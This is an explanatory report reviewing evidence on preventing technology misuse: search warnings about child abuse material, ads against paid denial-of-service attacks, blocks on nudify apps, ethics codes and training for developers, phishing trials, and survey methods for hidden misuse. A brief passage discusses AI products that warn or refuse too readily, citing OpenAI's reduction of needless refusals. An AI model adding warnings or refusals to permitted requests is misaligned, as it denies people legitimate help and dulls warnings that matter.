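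For ethical and legal reasons, the researchers could not recruit anyone under 18. They expect similar results at ages 15 to 17 because the warning is a simple statement of law. But in an earlier study they cite, adolescents gave lower effectiveness ratings than adults did to a warning that police might be called.

### Messages that lead to help

In autumn 2025, Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on wording, reported in *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*. They worked with a search engine for the dark web, a part of the internet designed to hide its users' identities. The search engine already blocked searches that suggested an interest in child sexual abuse material and showed a link to an anonymous self-help program instead. The researchers varied the message that came with the link.

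Eight of the nine messages were written to persuade. Two stressed the law and its consequences, two the harm to children, two the reader's ability to change, and two the shame and anxiety that the habit causes. In each pair, one message focused on risks or barriers and the other on the benefits of help or how easy it is to get. The ninth message was neutral and only described the program.

On seven days, the search engine chose the message at random and showed about 163,000 warnings. People clicked through to help after 12.2% of the neutral messages, and more often after each of the eight persuasive ones. The most effective message said that searching for and viewing the images adds to the harm to children. Its odds ratio of 1.76 compared with the neutral messages implies a click rate of about 20%. The messages about shame and anxiety increased clicks the least. These are percentages of warnings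 rather than people, so someone who searched 30 times is counted 30 times.

In an earlier survey by some of the same researchers, people expected messages about distress and self-control to be best at prompting others to seek help. A designer who relied on that survey would have picked weaker messages. The layout also mattered. An older, more cluttered page used before the experiment drew clicks 8.7% of the time, less than even the neutral message on the new page. But a click doesn't show that anyone completed the program, and the share of searches that triggered a warning did not detectably change.

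*Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) also reports a small change in behavior. In February 2025 Google replaced a warning that mainly explained how to report illegal material with one that stressed consequences and linked to confidential help. The researchers, several of whom work for Google, compared nine countries that got the new warning with five that had no warning before or after. They estimated that the new warning cut the share of sessions in which someone searched again by 3.8 percentage points (interval 2.6 to 5.0).

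Users clicked on a help service in 0.73% of sessions, far below the rate on the dark web, but Google's warning also appears to people who are following a news story or worried about a relative. In the United Kingdom, where the old warning already had a help button, the new wording and layout raised the share from 0.5% to 1.7%. Help services in five countries recorded more visitors, from about one extra a day in Ireland to 58 a day in Germany.

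Most research has measured whether people stop searching in the moment. Safe Online (2026), which funds work on protecting children online, notes there is little evidence on whether warnings lead people to professional help.

### Search ads against paid attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks for a few dollars, often to young gamers who want to knock an opponent offline, and many customers wrongly believe this is legal. The market for nudify apps is similar in that a beginner can cheaply buy a way to hurt someone he knows.

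From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google ads that appeared when people in the UK searched for booters, which are services that launch denial-of-service attacks for a fee. The ads said that the attacks were illegal. Ben Collier, who led an evaluation of the campaign, said in a University of Cambridge announcement that "you get a little tap on the shoulder" at the moment of curiosity.

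Collier and colleagues put attacks on British and American targets on a common scale. During 2017 the trend line had a slope of 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. While the ads ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British slope fell to −0.1, so attacks on British targets stopped growing. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues report in *Assessing the Aftermath* that the ads cost only a few thousand pounds and that their apparent effect vanished soon after they ended.

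The ads may not have caused the halt alone, since the agency was also visiting potential offenders at home and holding workshops for them (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023, *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*). Moneva and Leukfeldt evaluated seven similar campaigns in six European countries in 2021 and 2022, using neighboring countries without ads for comparison.

In five of the seven campaigns, any change could be due to chance. Attacks rose by 30% during one Dutch campaign and fell by 36% during a campaign in Portugal. If none of the campaigns had any effect, seven tests would still produce at least one false positive about 30% of the time, so two results in opposite directions are weak evidence of either harm or benefit.

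The ads may still have reduced attacks, however. The number of attacks varies so much from week to week that the Finnish estimate is compatible with anything from about a quarter fewer attacks to 70% more. Many attackers also live outside the country they attack. In one booter's records, 48% of attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands. If that share is typical, ads that cut Dutch demand by a fifth would cut attacks on Dutch targets by only about a tenth, which would be hard to detect in such data.

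*Alerting Consciences to Reduce Cybercrime* (Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon, 2022) compared four ads over 14 weeks in the first Dutch campaign. Google did not offer random assignment, so the ads ran in turn.

| Type of ad | Message | Clicks per 100 views |
|---|---|---|
| Social | The attacks ruin the game for everyone | 9.3 |
| Threat | The attacks are illegal | 7.6 |
| Information | Learn how the attacks affect gaming | 7.0 |
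| Alternative | Play fair and train your skills | 5.4 |

The social ad drew reliably more clicks than the threat, but clicks are a poor measure of deterrence because someone the threat scares off has no reason to click on it. About 85% of those who clicked left the campaign's page at once. Of every 100 people who saw the social ad, about nine clicked and one or two stayed, typically for less than 20 seconds, so almost everyone saw only the few words in the ad. A better test of deterrence would randomly assign regions to one ad or the other and count the attacks in each.

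Warnings shown to hackers who have already broken into a computer have had equally mixed results. In the experiments that Moneva and colleagues review, these banners did not prevent first intrusions, and only some shortened the visit. Critics suspect that many of the supposed hackers were automated programs, which warnings cannot deter.

Police have also closed the booters themselves. In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 web addresses belonging to the largest services, and in May 2023 it seized 13 more. Vu and colleagues found that the first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20–40%, but for six weeks at most. The second had little effect. Over half of the sites in the first wave came back, typically within a day, and every site in the second wave did. The sites that returned at new addresses had 80–90% fewer visitors than before.

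Visitors to a seized address also saw a police notice. The British agency ran fake booters that let people register and then told them they had been dealing with the police. Discussions on hacker forums suggest that the operation made some users feel less safe, which matters because deterrence depends on people expecting to be caught.

### Honor codes and warnings of detection

Universities often ask students to sign an honor code before an exam, while others warn students that they will be caught if they cheat. In 2015 Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues compared the two approaches in online exams with 632 students in India and in a paid online task with 2,378 people, measuring cheating directly instead of asking people about it. The honor code reduced cheating slightly, but the difference could be due to chance. A stern warning about the consequences roughly halved cheating in both settings.

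A pledge can backfire. In a field experiment on university exams, Tobias Cagala, Ulrich Glogowsky and Johannes Rincke found that students who had signed a declaration not to cheat copied more from their neighbors than those who had not. Close monitoring stopped the copying. Students may have copied more because the request made cheating seem common, much as the anti-drug ads may have done for marijuana.

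Some of the early enthusiasm for honesty reminders came from research that has not held up. In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported that people who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments did not cheat on a paid task, but a 2018 replication in 19 laboratories found no such effect. A well-known 2012 paper claimed that people are more honest when they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom. The journal retracted the paper in 2021 because of evidence that some of the data were fabricated.

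Moral appeals sometimes work when little is at stake. In 2013 Gerald Pruckner and Rupert Sausgruber reported an experiment with newspapers that customers in Austria paid for on trust. A note appealing to honesty raised the average payment, but a reminder of the law did not. A student at risk of failing a course has much more to gain from cheating than a customer has from not paying for a newspaper.

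A warning that AI-written essays will be detected depends on the teacher being able to detect them. Detection software misses some AI-written essays and flags some human-written ones, and the warning loses its force once students learn that classmates got away with it. The teacher whose students began to acknowledge their AI use had shown them beforehand that undisclosed use could be spotted. A school without a reliable detection method could give a warning it can carry out, such as that teachers will ask randomly chosen students to explain their essays in person.

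### A warning or a block

The simplest alternative to a warning is to block the act at that point. Suppose 100 people try to open a nudify tool through a search engine. If a warning had the same relative effect as the Australian text warning, 28 would turn back. If 7 of those 28 then found a tool some other way, the warning would have prevented 21 attempts. Removing the search result would stop all 100 there, but if 70 of them went elsewhere, it would have prevented 30. The 7 and the 70 are invented, and the comparison depends on them. If 80 of the blocked people went elsewhere, removal would prevent 20 attempts, slightly fewer than the warning.

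Several companies and governments have tried blocking, and the results depend on how much remains accessible. Lai (2025), in *A year on*, tested three large search engines in November 2025 with a broadband filter switched on and still found 21 nudify sites on the first pages of results, none of which checked visitors' ages. App stores have been slow to act, often removing apps only after outsiders pointed them out. Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* reports that Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven after one such complaint, a few months after each company had removed more than two dozen.

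The stores can make nudify apps harder to find. *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by ISD, a research group that studies online harm, reports that common search terms still brought up nudify apps in both stores in March 2026 but no longer did in June. ISD also found over 600 identical ads for nudify tools that had reached British users of Facebook and Instagram in 2025, although their owner, Meta, had promised to act against such promotion. So a teenager who can't find an app in a store may still see one advertised.

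Closing one large site may do little if others stay open. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examines three sites that continued to host sexual deepfakes after the Take It Down Act and the closure of a major deepfake site. The researchers used other content on the same sites to estimate how many sexual deepfakes people would have posted without the law and the closure. The actual number stayed at or above that estimate on all three sites. The study covers people who already posted such material, and they are probably more determined than a 14-year-old who has just heard of an app.

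Warnings and blocks can also work together. Chad Steel found that searches for child sexual abuse material fell by 67% over twelve months after Google and Microsoft combined the two measures, though how much each contributed is unknown. Google was already filtering the results in all the countries that Umbach and colleagues studied, so the new warning brought an improvement even where a block was in place. This suggests that people who find nothing may still respond to an explanation and an offer of help.

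A block suits nudify tools better than a warning alone, because the tools have hardly any legitimate use and their operators don't want to discourage customers. A search engine could remove the tools from its results and show a message instead. In *Think Twice Before You Search*, Nagaraj Rao and Thakur are working on how to design such messages for people who search for intimate images shared without consent, including images made with AI. The message could say that making the picture would hurt the person in it, and link to confidential advice for someone who has already made one.

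When a general chatbot refuses a request, it can block the request and show a message in the same reply. None of the trials above showed its message inside an AI tool, so their results may not apply to chatbots. A company could test this cheaply by randomly varying the wording of refusals and counting how many users rephrase the request and try again, though it couldn't see whether they went to another company's product.

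Computer users also respond less to a warning the more often they see it, and may even ignore a new one that resembles others they have dismissed, according to *When information security depends on font size*. If an AI product warns too readily, people will learn to click past the warnings that matter. In February 2025 OpenAI removed some of the orange boxes that told ChatGPT users their message might break its rules, as part of an effort to cut needless warnings and refusals.

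Blocking schoolwork requests in a general chatbot makes little sense, because the chatbot can't determine whether a student's teacher allows help with an outline. A reminder fits better on the page where students hand in their work, since the school controls that page and knows the teacher's rule. Before a student submits an essay, the reminder could show the rule and ask which AI tools the student used.

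## Codes, courses and training for developers

Warnings and blocks act on people who want to use a harmful tool. Professional bodies, universities and companies try to influence the people who build and release such tools, using codes of ethics, courses and workplace training. These programs might change four kinds of behavior, and ignorance explains some of them much better than others.

| Behavior | Example | Likely reason | Record it leaves |
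|---|---|---|---|
| Building or releasing a harmful tool | Selling a nudify app | Money, since the seller knows what the app does | The listing in an app store |
| Skipping a safety test | Releasing an image generator without checking whether it makes nudes of real people | A deadline, or nobody asked for the test | Test and release logs |
| Leaving out documentation | Publishing a model without describing its known failures | Extra work for little reward | The model's public page |
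| Failing to raise a concern | Noticing a skipped test and keeping quiet | Fear, or doubt that anyone would act | Usually none |

A course might help an engineer who doesn't know that a test exists or whom to tell about a problem, but the seller of a nudify app would learn little from it.

### Reading a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, publishes a code of ethics meant to guide decisions in computing. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code's effect in an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers who had at least five years' experience.

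Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version of the code and let them open the full text.

Everyone then responded to 11 vignettes, each a short description of a dilemma. The researchers adapted most of them from questions programmers had posted online, on topics such as collecting user data and being honest with customers. One resembled the Dieselgate scandal, in which Volkswagen cars ran software that cut emissions only during official tests. Each vignette offered two actions and an "unsure" option.

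The code made no statistically significant difference to any vignette, for students or professionals. In the Dieselgate vignette, based on the published counts, 43% of professionals who saw the code were willing to build the cheating software, compared with 38% of those who did not. Among students, the figures were 17% and 21%. For both groups combined, the 95% confidence interval for the code's effect runs from about 12 percentage points fewer people willing to build the software to 16 points more, so the experiment could have missed a useful benefit. The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared the code with a vaguer appeal to ethics.

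Vignettes also simplify the decision. A real developer can ask a colleague, propose a compromise or delay, and may have a boss waiting for the answer. A program can change what people say they would do more easily than what they do, because choosing the ethical answer on a questionnaire has no consequences for them. A code that doesn't change those answers probably won't change decisions that do have consequences by persuasion alone. It might still help in ways that a vignette can't test, for example by giving an employee grounds to refuse an order.

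The experiment replicated, with software developers, a 1998 study by Margaret Anne Cleek and Sherry Lynn Leonard, which found that corporate codes had no significant effect on business students' answers. Several other studies outside computing found that people made fewer unethical choices when a code was present. Nobody appears to have repeated the ACM experiment with a larger group of developers.

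McNamara and colleagues did find one difference. Nineteen students mentioned Dieselgate when asked whether they recognized any news stories, and none of them would build the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students. Known cases may therefore influence people more than principles do, but the study did not randomly assign students to know about Dieselgate. Students who follow such news may already care more about ethics, and anyone who recognized the case also knew which answer would look bad.

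### Ethics teaching in computing degrees

A degree gives teachers several years to teach ethics, compared with the few minutes it takes to read a code of ethics. Many universities have a separate course on computing ethics. Others follow Harvard's Embedded EthiCS program, which adds ethics sessions to ordinary technical courses so that students see ethics as part of their own subject.

Evaluators of embedded ethics teaching have mostly asked students how they feel about it. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the main evaluations. In Harvard's pilot, 85% of students agreed that the ethics lecture had increased their interest in the moral issues it covered. Horton and colleagues found that first-year students reported more interest in ethics, and more confidence in dealing with ethical problems, after one module. Adding more modules in the same semester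 did not raise their confidence further. Scores fell between semesters and recovered after another module, which is a reason to spread the teaching out.

These are all immediate outcomes, and it is uncertain whether what students learn carries over even from one class to another. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) notes that nobody seems to have tested whether teaching ethics in theory of computing courses improves students' ethical reasoning in later technical courses.

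Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 464 American computing students and professionals for *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*. Those who had taken an ethics or professionalism course were more confident that they could handle ethical issues (by about 0.30 on a standardized scale) and that workplaces would respond to concerns (0.27). Among the 132 people in the analysis of workplace action, those who said they had acted on an ethical problem, for example by telling a manager or refusing a project, also scored higher on both kinds of confidence.

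The researchers did not report whether people who had taken a course acted more often, so their results don't establish that courses increase action by building confidence. The link between confidence and action was only about 0.2. Even if courses do raise confidence and confidence does lead to action, a course would raise action by roughly 0.06 on the same scale through either kind of confidence. Acting may also build confidence, since someone who raised a concern and got a good response will feel more confident afterwards.

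People who had taken an ethics course also agreed more with statements such as that computing can solve any problem given enough resources (0.17). If the courses caused this, they may be teaching some students to see an ethical problem as a bug to fix, when the right decision might be not to build the product. The survey can't establish that the courses were the cause, because people who choose or have to take them may already differ from others.

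Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, nearly all from universities that taught ethics, to compare their stated values with their choices in the search for a first job. Respondents ranked ethics last of six considerations, with an average rank of 5.0, compared with 2.3 for pay. About 65% had applied to at least one of five large technology companies. Of those who had concerns about a practice and had applied to a company linked to it, only 55% said that learning of the link made them less likely to apply. Some argued that the company would hire someone else anyway, and one wrote that more money "means further compromised morals."

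The survey shows that students can have an ethical concern and set it aside when a salary is at stake. It can't show that ethics teaching failed, because it had no comparison group without that teaching and because applying to Microsoft or Apple isn't misuse.

In the same survey, about 22% of respondents were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but they estimated that only 1% of people in their field were. For harm to mental health, the figures were 23% and 6%. If respondents do underestimate their colleagues' concern, a course could correct this with accurate figures, as norm campaigns do for drinking. Developers who know that colleagues share a worry may be more willing to voice it. However, people who volunteer for such a survey may be more concerned than their field as a whole, in which case their estimates could be closer to the truth than they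 appear.

### Responsible-AI training at work

Companies use the term "responsible AI" for their efforts to prevent harm from AI products, such as training, guidelines, checklists and review meetings. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do this work. It found that awareness has grown and the tools have spread, but many staff still lack training and support from their organization. Of these studies, 106 used interviews and only two included a controlled experiment, so they describe what goes wrong in some detail but provide little evidence about which remedies work.

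Evaluations of workplace courses often measure quiz scores but not behavior. *AI Advocate* (2026), an account of a company program on general AI skills, reports that the share of people with top scores rose from 46% (21 people) before training to 62% (50 people) after. About 46 people therefore took the first test and 81 the second, so some of the rise may come from differences in who took each test.

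*Think First, Verify Always* (2025) tested a short training on AI risks against a control group. After the training, 52% of participants chose acceptable answers to a question about whether to name colleagues who had fallen for scam emails, compared with 36% of controls. As in the ACM experiment, the case was imagined, but here the training changed people's answers.

For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues sat in on meetings at one technology organization and interviewed its staff. A governance team had prepared responsible-AI templates, step-by-step workflows and training modules, but most data scientists ignored them. One filled in the parts of a template that helped with her immediate task and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team completed its templates afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied.

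The researchers then replaced the forms with short, surprising stories, written by a language model, about harm that a practitioner's own kind of system might cause. In one, an AI maintenance system learns that hardly anyone uses a certain elevator and delays its repairs, trapping the disabled employee who depends on it. In an experiment with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent about ten times as long identifying possible harms as those who read ordinary ones, and they identified more kinds of harm. As in the Dieselgate result, a specific case held people's attention better than a principle. But noticing a harm during a study session doesn't mean a practitioner would delay a product because of it.

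### Phishing training, where employers can count the clicks

The best evidence on adult workplace training comes from training against phishing, not AI misuse. Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their own fake phishing emails and train anyone who clicks. They can measure behavior by counting clicks instead of asking people about it.

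*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a randomized trial at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The hospital randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups and sent each employee one fake email a month for eight months in 2023. In four groups, anyone who clicked saw a training page, which was either plain text or an interactive exercise, and either general or about the email they had clicked on. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw only an error message.

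| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Odds of clicking, trained groups against control | 0.905 (0.863 to 0.950) |
| Average difference in click rate | 1.7 percentage points |
| Click rate for the least and most convincing emails | 1.8% and 30.8% |
| Employees who clicked at least once in eight months | 56% |
| Training sessions that employees completed | 24% |

The phishing training had a small effect, preventing one or two clicks per email for every 100 employees in the program. The content of the email mattered far more. A message about vacation policy fooled 31% of its recipients, while one about an Outlook password fooled fewer than 2%.

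The effect was small partly because few people got the training. Only those who clicked saw a training page, so in the second month only about one in ten people in the training groups had seen one. More than half of all sessions ended within ten seconds. The trial is therefore better evidence about training as employers deliver it than about what an attentive employee could learn.

People who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who were given one but didn't finish it. They may have been more careful to begin with. People who completed several text-only sessions had about 18% higher odds of clicking for each one they completed. The sessions may have done harm, or the odds may be higher because only people who keep clicking can complete several sessions. Ho and colleagues adjusted for earlier clicks, but that may not remove the whole difference.

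The hospital also required a longer security course every year. Employees who had taken it recently showed no detectable difference in clicks from those who had taken it longer ago. That comparison was not randomized, and nearly everyone had taken the course at some point, so it can't show how employees would behave without it. But if the course had a strong effect that faded over months, as earlier research on quizzes would predict, recent trainees should have done better.

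Earlier trials were no more favorable. In a 15-month study of 14,000 corporate employees, Daniele Lain and colleagues found that people who received training clicked on phishing emails more often than those who did not. In a later, smaller study by Lain, training helped a little, but no more than emails that only warned of consequences for clicking again, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the reminder.

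The hospital trial of phishing training is a reason to expect only modest effects from training developers, but it is a rough guide to their size. Phishing training is easier in one way, because employees don't want to be fooled, whereas developers save time by skipping safety tests, so their training has to work against their interest. It is harder in another way, because a click takes a second and often results from inattention, while a decision to release a product can take weeks.

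### Deadlines, incentives and authority

Training changes what one person knows or intends, but in a company that person may not make the decision. According to McNamara and colleagues, Volkswagen's software engineers raised objections to the cheating software with management but not with the authorities, and the cars went on sale. Training them to recognize the problem better would have added little, since they had already recognized it.

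A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the manager who hears a concern. Suppose five developers notice that their team has skipped a safety test, and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Training that increases each person's chance to 30% increases this to about 83%. If the manager delays the release in one out of ten cases where someone reports the problem, the training increases the chance of a delay from about 7% to 8%. If there is no training but the manager delays the release in half of those cases, the chance of a delay is about 34%.

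Developers who raise a concern and see nothing happen are less likely to try again, so a manager who ignores concerns can undo the training. In the survey by Padiyath and colleagues, people who had acted on a problem were also more likely to believe that workplaces respond, which is consistent with this.

At the organization that Nahar and colleagues observed, staff treated neglecting responsible AI as a smaller risk than missing client deadlines. They may have judged their own position correctly, if a late delivery would hurt them but a skipped form would not. Another training module would not change that calculation, but requiring the form before delivery might.

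### Required steps, checklists and licenses

Rules that apply when people make a decision can change conduct quickly, at least where someone checks. In 2004 leading medical journals announced that they would stop publishing clinical trials that had not been registered in advance. The number of trials on the main American registry rose by 73% in the five months around the September 2005 deadline. Researchers had known for years why registration mattered, but now they had to register their trials to publish in these journals.

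NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced a reproducibility checklist for its 2019 meeting and told authors it expected them to share their code. The proportion of accepted papers with code rose from about half to about three-quarters. Code sharing was already becoming more common, so the policy may not explain the whole increase.

A checklist can also become a formality. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that adopted a safety checklist. Staff there had agreed to take part and received help in using it. When Ontario later required checklists in its hospitals, David Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths, although hospitals reported nearly universal use. A company that requires a safety form may likewise end up with completed forms but no testing. It would do better to have its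 release system check for the test result itself.

Such checks now extend to AI agents that write code. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) examines developers' instruction files for these agents in 8,893 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. About 61% of the projects had at least one ethics-related instruction, and those on accountability mostly told the agent to stop and wait for a person's approval. The study covers only the instructions, so it can't show whether the agents followed them or whether anyone read the work before approving it.

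Some developers release models under responsible-use licenses, which forbid listed uses such as harming children or harassing people. Daniel McDuff and colleagues estimated that about 40,000 software and model projects had adopted such licenses by the end of 2023, but that figure doesn't show whether users comply. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out under a license of this kind in 2022, and people still adapted it to make sexual images of real people. Someone who wants to make a fake nude can ignore the terms, and the developer may never find out. A license is more useful against an identifiable company, and it gives a hosting site a clear reason to remove a project that breaks it.

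The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes some safety work a legal duty for developers, not just a company rule. It amended the EU's AI Act to ban AI systems intended to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans releasing, without reasonable safeguards, a system that could foreseeably be used to make such images. The bans apply from December 2, 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, so it is too early to know whether fewer such tools will appear.

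### The EU's AI-literacy duty

The same regulation weakened the AI Act's main training requirement. Since February 2025, Article 4 had required companies that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The Act's definition of AI literacy includes awareness of the harm that AI can cause.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing companies' direct duty and asking governments to encourage AI literacy instead. The European Parliament refused, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas. A compromise entered into force on July 27, 2026. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" of their staff and of others who operate AI systems for them, considering people's knowledge and training, the setting, and whom the system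 will affect. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy. The EU justified the change by citing the burden on companies, especially small ones.

The article doesn't prescribe a course, test or certificate. The Commission's guidance on the old wording advised companies to keep a record of their training and other measures, and said they needed no outside certificate. Its set of questions and answers, *AI Literacy*, also warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply with the new version.

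A company can therefore meet the duty by showing that it made a reasonable effort to train people, whether or not they behave differently afterwards. The hospital in the phishing trial could have produced good training records, since about 84% of its employees were up to date with their annual security course in an average month, but more than half of its employees clicked on a fake email within eight months. To find out whether its training worked, an AI company would have to check its release logs to see whether trained teams skipped fewer safety tests.

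## Measuring misuse that people hide

Evaluators of school programs usually ask students whether they have made a fake nude at home or handed in a chatbot's essay as their own, because no log records which students have done so. Students have good reasons to hide misuse, and a program against it can give them another, so reported misuse may fall even if behavior hasn't changed.

### How a lesson can change answers but not behavior

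People tend to give answers that others would approve of, which researchers call social desirability bias. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, reviewed studies that checked people's answers against evidence of what they had done. They distinguish three motives for hiding something: fear of punishment, fear of what others will think, and the wish to think well of oneself. Anonymity can ease the first two but not the third. In one of the studies, 85% of the Ugandan businesses that had evaded tax denied it.

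If students hid misuse equally often with and without a lesson, a survey would undercount offenders but still show by what proportion the lesson had reduced their number. But a lesson can change how honestly students answer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 students who took an ethics course have made a fake nude, as have 50 of 1,000 who did not take it. Half of the untrained offenders admit it, which gives 25. The course has taught the trained offenders how badly people think of the act, so only 30% of them admit it, which gives 15. The survey then shows 40% less misuse in the trained group, although the two groups behaved identically.

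Drug education may have led some young people to hide past drug use. *Recanting of Previous Reports of Alcohol Consumption* describes a study in which young people who had received drug education in the past year were more likely to take back earlier reports of using cannabis. A student who reports having tried cannabis one year and never having tried it the next must have given a wrong answer at least once. An evaluator can ask in two surveys whether students have ever misused AI and count these reversals. If they are more common among trained students, some of the apparent improvement is probably false.

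Students have even more reason to give the approved answer if the teacher who taught the lesson also collects the forms. When participants may be answering to please, the prevention standards of Gottfredson and colleagues require someone other than the people delivering the program to collect at least one measure. Contact with a stranger can also affect answers. In a Norwegian experiment that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, 4.2% of people interviewed by phone overstated their voting, compared with 2.8% of those who answered online.

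Some people exaggerate instead. Teenagers may claim drug use to impress classmates or amuse themselves. *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys* describes a sample of high school students in which 4% said they had used "bindro," a drug that does not exist. That is twice the share of teenagers who told Thorn they had made a deepfake nude, so a few false claims could badly distort such a figure. Researchers can ask about an invented nudify app and check how the results change without the students who claim to have used it. While students may hide their AI use, employees may overstate theirs if their employer wants them to use it, as the economist Alex Imas agrees in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*.

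A researcher may also have to report a named student who admits to making a sexual image of a classmate, depending on local law. Leaving names off the form may not keep students anonymous, because gender and date of birth can identify someone within a class. The evaluator should check the reporting rules and whether students could be identified before promising confidentiality. Every student should also get the contact details of a support service, since some of them will have been targets of misuse.

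### Six measures, from weak to strong

Evaluators can choose among several kinds of measure, and the cheapest ones reveal the least about behavior.

| Measure | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Students rate the course | Whether anyone learned anything or acted differently |
| Knowledge | A quiz on the law about deepfakes | Whether students act on what they know, or knew it already |
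| Intention | "Would you ever make a fake nude?" | How students behave when they are tempted and have an app at hand |
| Admitted conduct | "Have you made one in the past month?" | Acts that students hide, forget or don't regard as misuse |
| Observed conduct | Staff watch for forbidden help during a test | Acts in other places, and how people behave unobserved |
| Incidents | Confirmed fake nudes in a school year | Cases that nobody discovers or reports |

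In *Increasing Youth Safety and Responsible Behavior Online*, Jones and Finkelhor explain why satisfaction surveys and quizzes given at the end of a lesson aren't evidence that a program works. Favorable ratings may come from young people who never needed the program. Quiz answers may be easy to guess, and a student who answers correctly may still behave as before when back at a computer.

Questions about conduct are better, but the answers depend on what students think the question covers. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025) reports that about a third of the programming students who had generated code with AI admitted plagiarizing with it. In the survey of American undergraduates that Kapoor described, at least 9% of AI users said they had cheated with AI. The two surveys asked different students about different things, so the gap doesn't show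 that either group lied. Dickey and colleagues' students reported no extra AI use on homework after a lab on AI, but the researchers don't treat that answer as evidence about misconduct because they had no logs to check it against.

Asking students about their classmates' AI use may get around some of the shame of admitting their own. For *Underreporting of AI use*, Imas, Yier Ling and Alex Kale asked 338 university students about both. The two answers differed by 30 percentage points, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in California, which notes that students may have understated their own use, overestimated their peers' use, or both. Students often overestimate how much their peers drink and may do the same with AI use, so the gap can't be treated as a measure of lying.

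In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), most of the 19 computing students interviewed hid their AI use from classmates and instructors, for example by closing tabs or dimming the screen. Eight of them felt comfortable telling close friends or people who were openly using AI.

### Why more reports can be good news

Incidents are the best measure in principle because they are the harm a program is meant to prevent. But schools count only reported incidents, and a good program may increase the share of victims who come forward.

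Suppose 20 students in a district are targets of fake nudes one year and four tell the school. After a program, 15 students are targets and six tell the school. Reports have risen by half while abuse has fallen by a quarter. Judged by reports alone, the program would seem to have failed. Reports can also fall without a drop in abuse, because students may stop trusting a school that punishes them harshly. Jones and Finkelhor suggest that a program could aim to double the share of students who report online problems to a parent, school or website.

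An anonymous survey can help distinguish how often abuse happens from how often victims trust adults enough to report it. The survey would ask all students whether anyone has made a sexual image of them and, if so, whether they told an adult. Victims have less to fear from answering than offenders do, though some will still be too ashamed to say it happened and others will not know that an image exists.

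Official records can also miss misuse completely. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared donated ChatGPT histories with the donors' records on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. They confirmed 61 cases in which someone had used ChatGPT on a study whose instructions forbade AI. The participant was paid in all 60 cases that had a payment decision, so counting rejected work would have found none of this misuse.

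### List experiments

A list experiment lets people admit to a sensitive behavior without revealing who admitted to it. Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups. One group receives a short list of harmless statements, and the other receives the same list plus a statement about the sensitive behavior. Participants report only how many of the statements are true of them. Because the groups were assigned randomly, the difference between their average counts estimates the share of people who have engaged in the behavior.

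In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto (2024) asked 1,386 undergraduates at a Vietnamese university how many statements on a list were true of them, but not which ones. The control group's list had four harmless statements, such as planning to take a summer course. Another group's list added a statement about having cheated on assignments or tests with ChatGPT. The average counts were 1.821 and 2.058, and the difference of 0.237 means that about 23.7% had cheated this way. When the researchers asked the control group directly, only 9.6% said they had.

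This privacy makes the estimate much less precise, because the harmless statements add random variation. The 95% confidence interval for the 23.7% estimate is about 10% to 37%. Estimates for smaller groups are even less precise. Among women in their later years of study, the estimated cheating rate was about 33%, 43 points higher than among newer female students. This implies an impossible rate of about minus 10% for the newer students.

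A third group's list included a statement about planning to cheat with ChatGPT in the future. For this statement, the list experiment and the direct question gave similar estimates, 21.6% and 22.5%. Perhaps students hid past cheating more than plans to cheat because a university can punish only what they have done.

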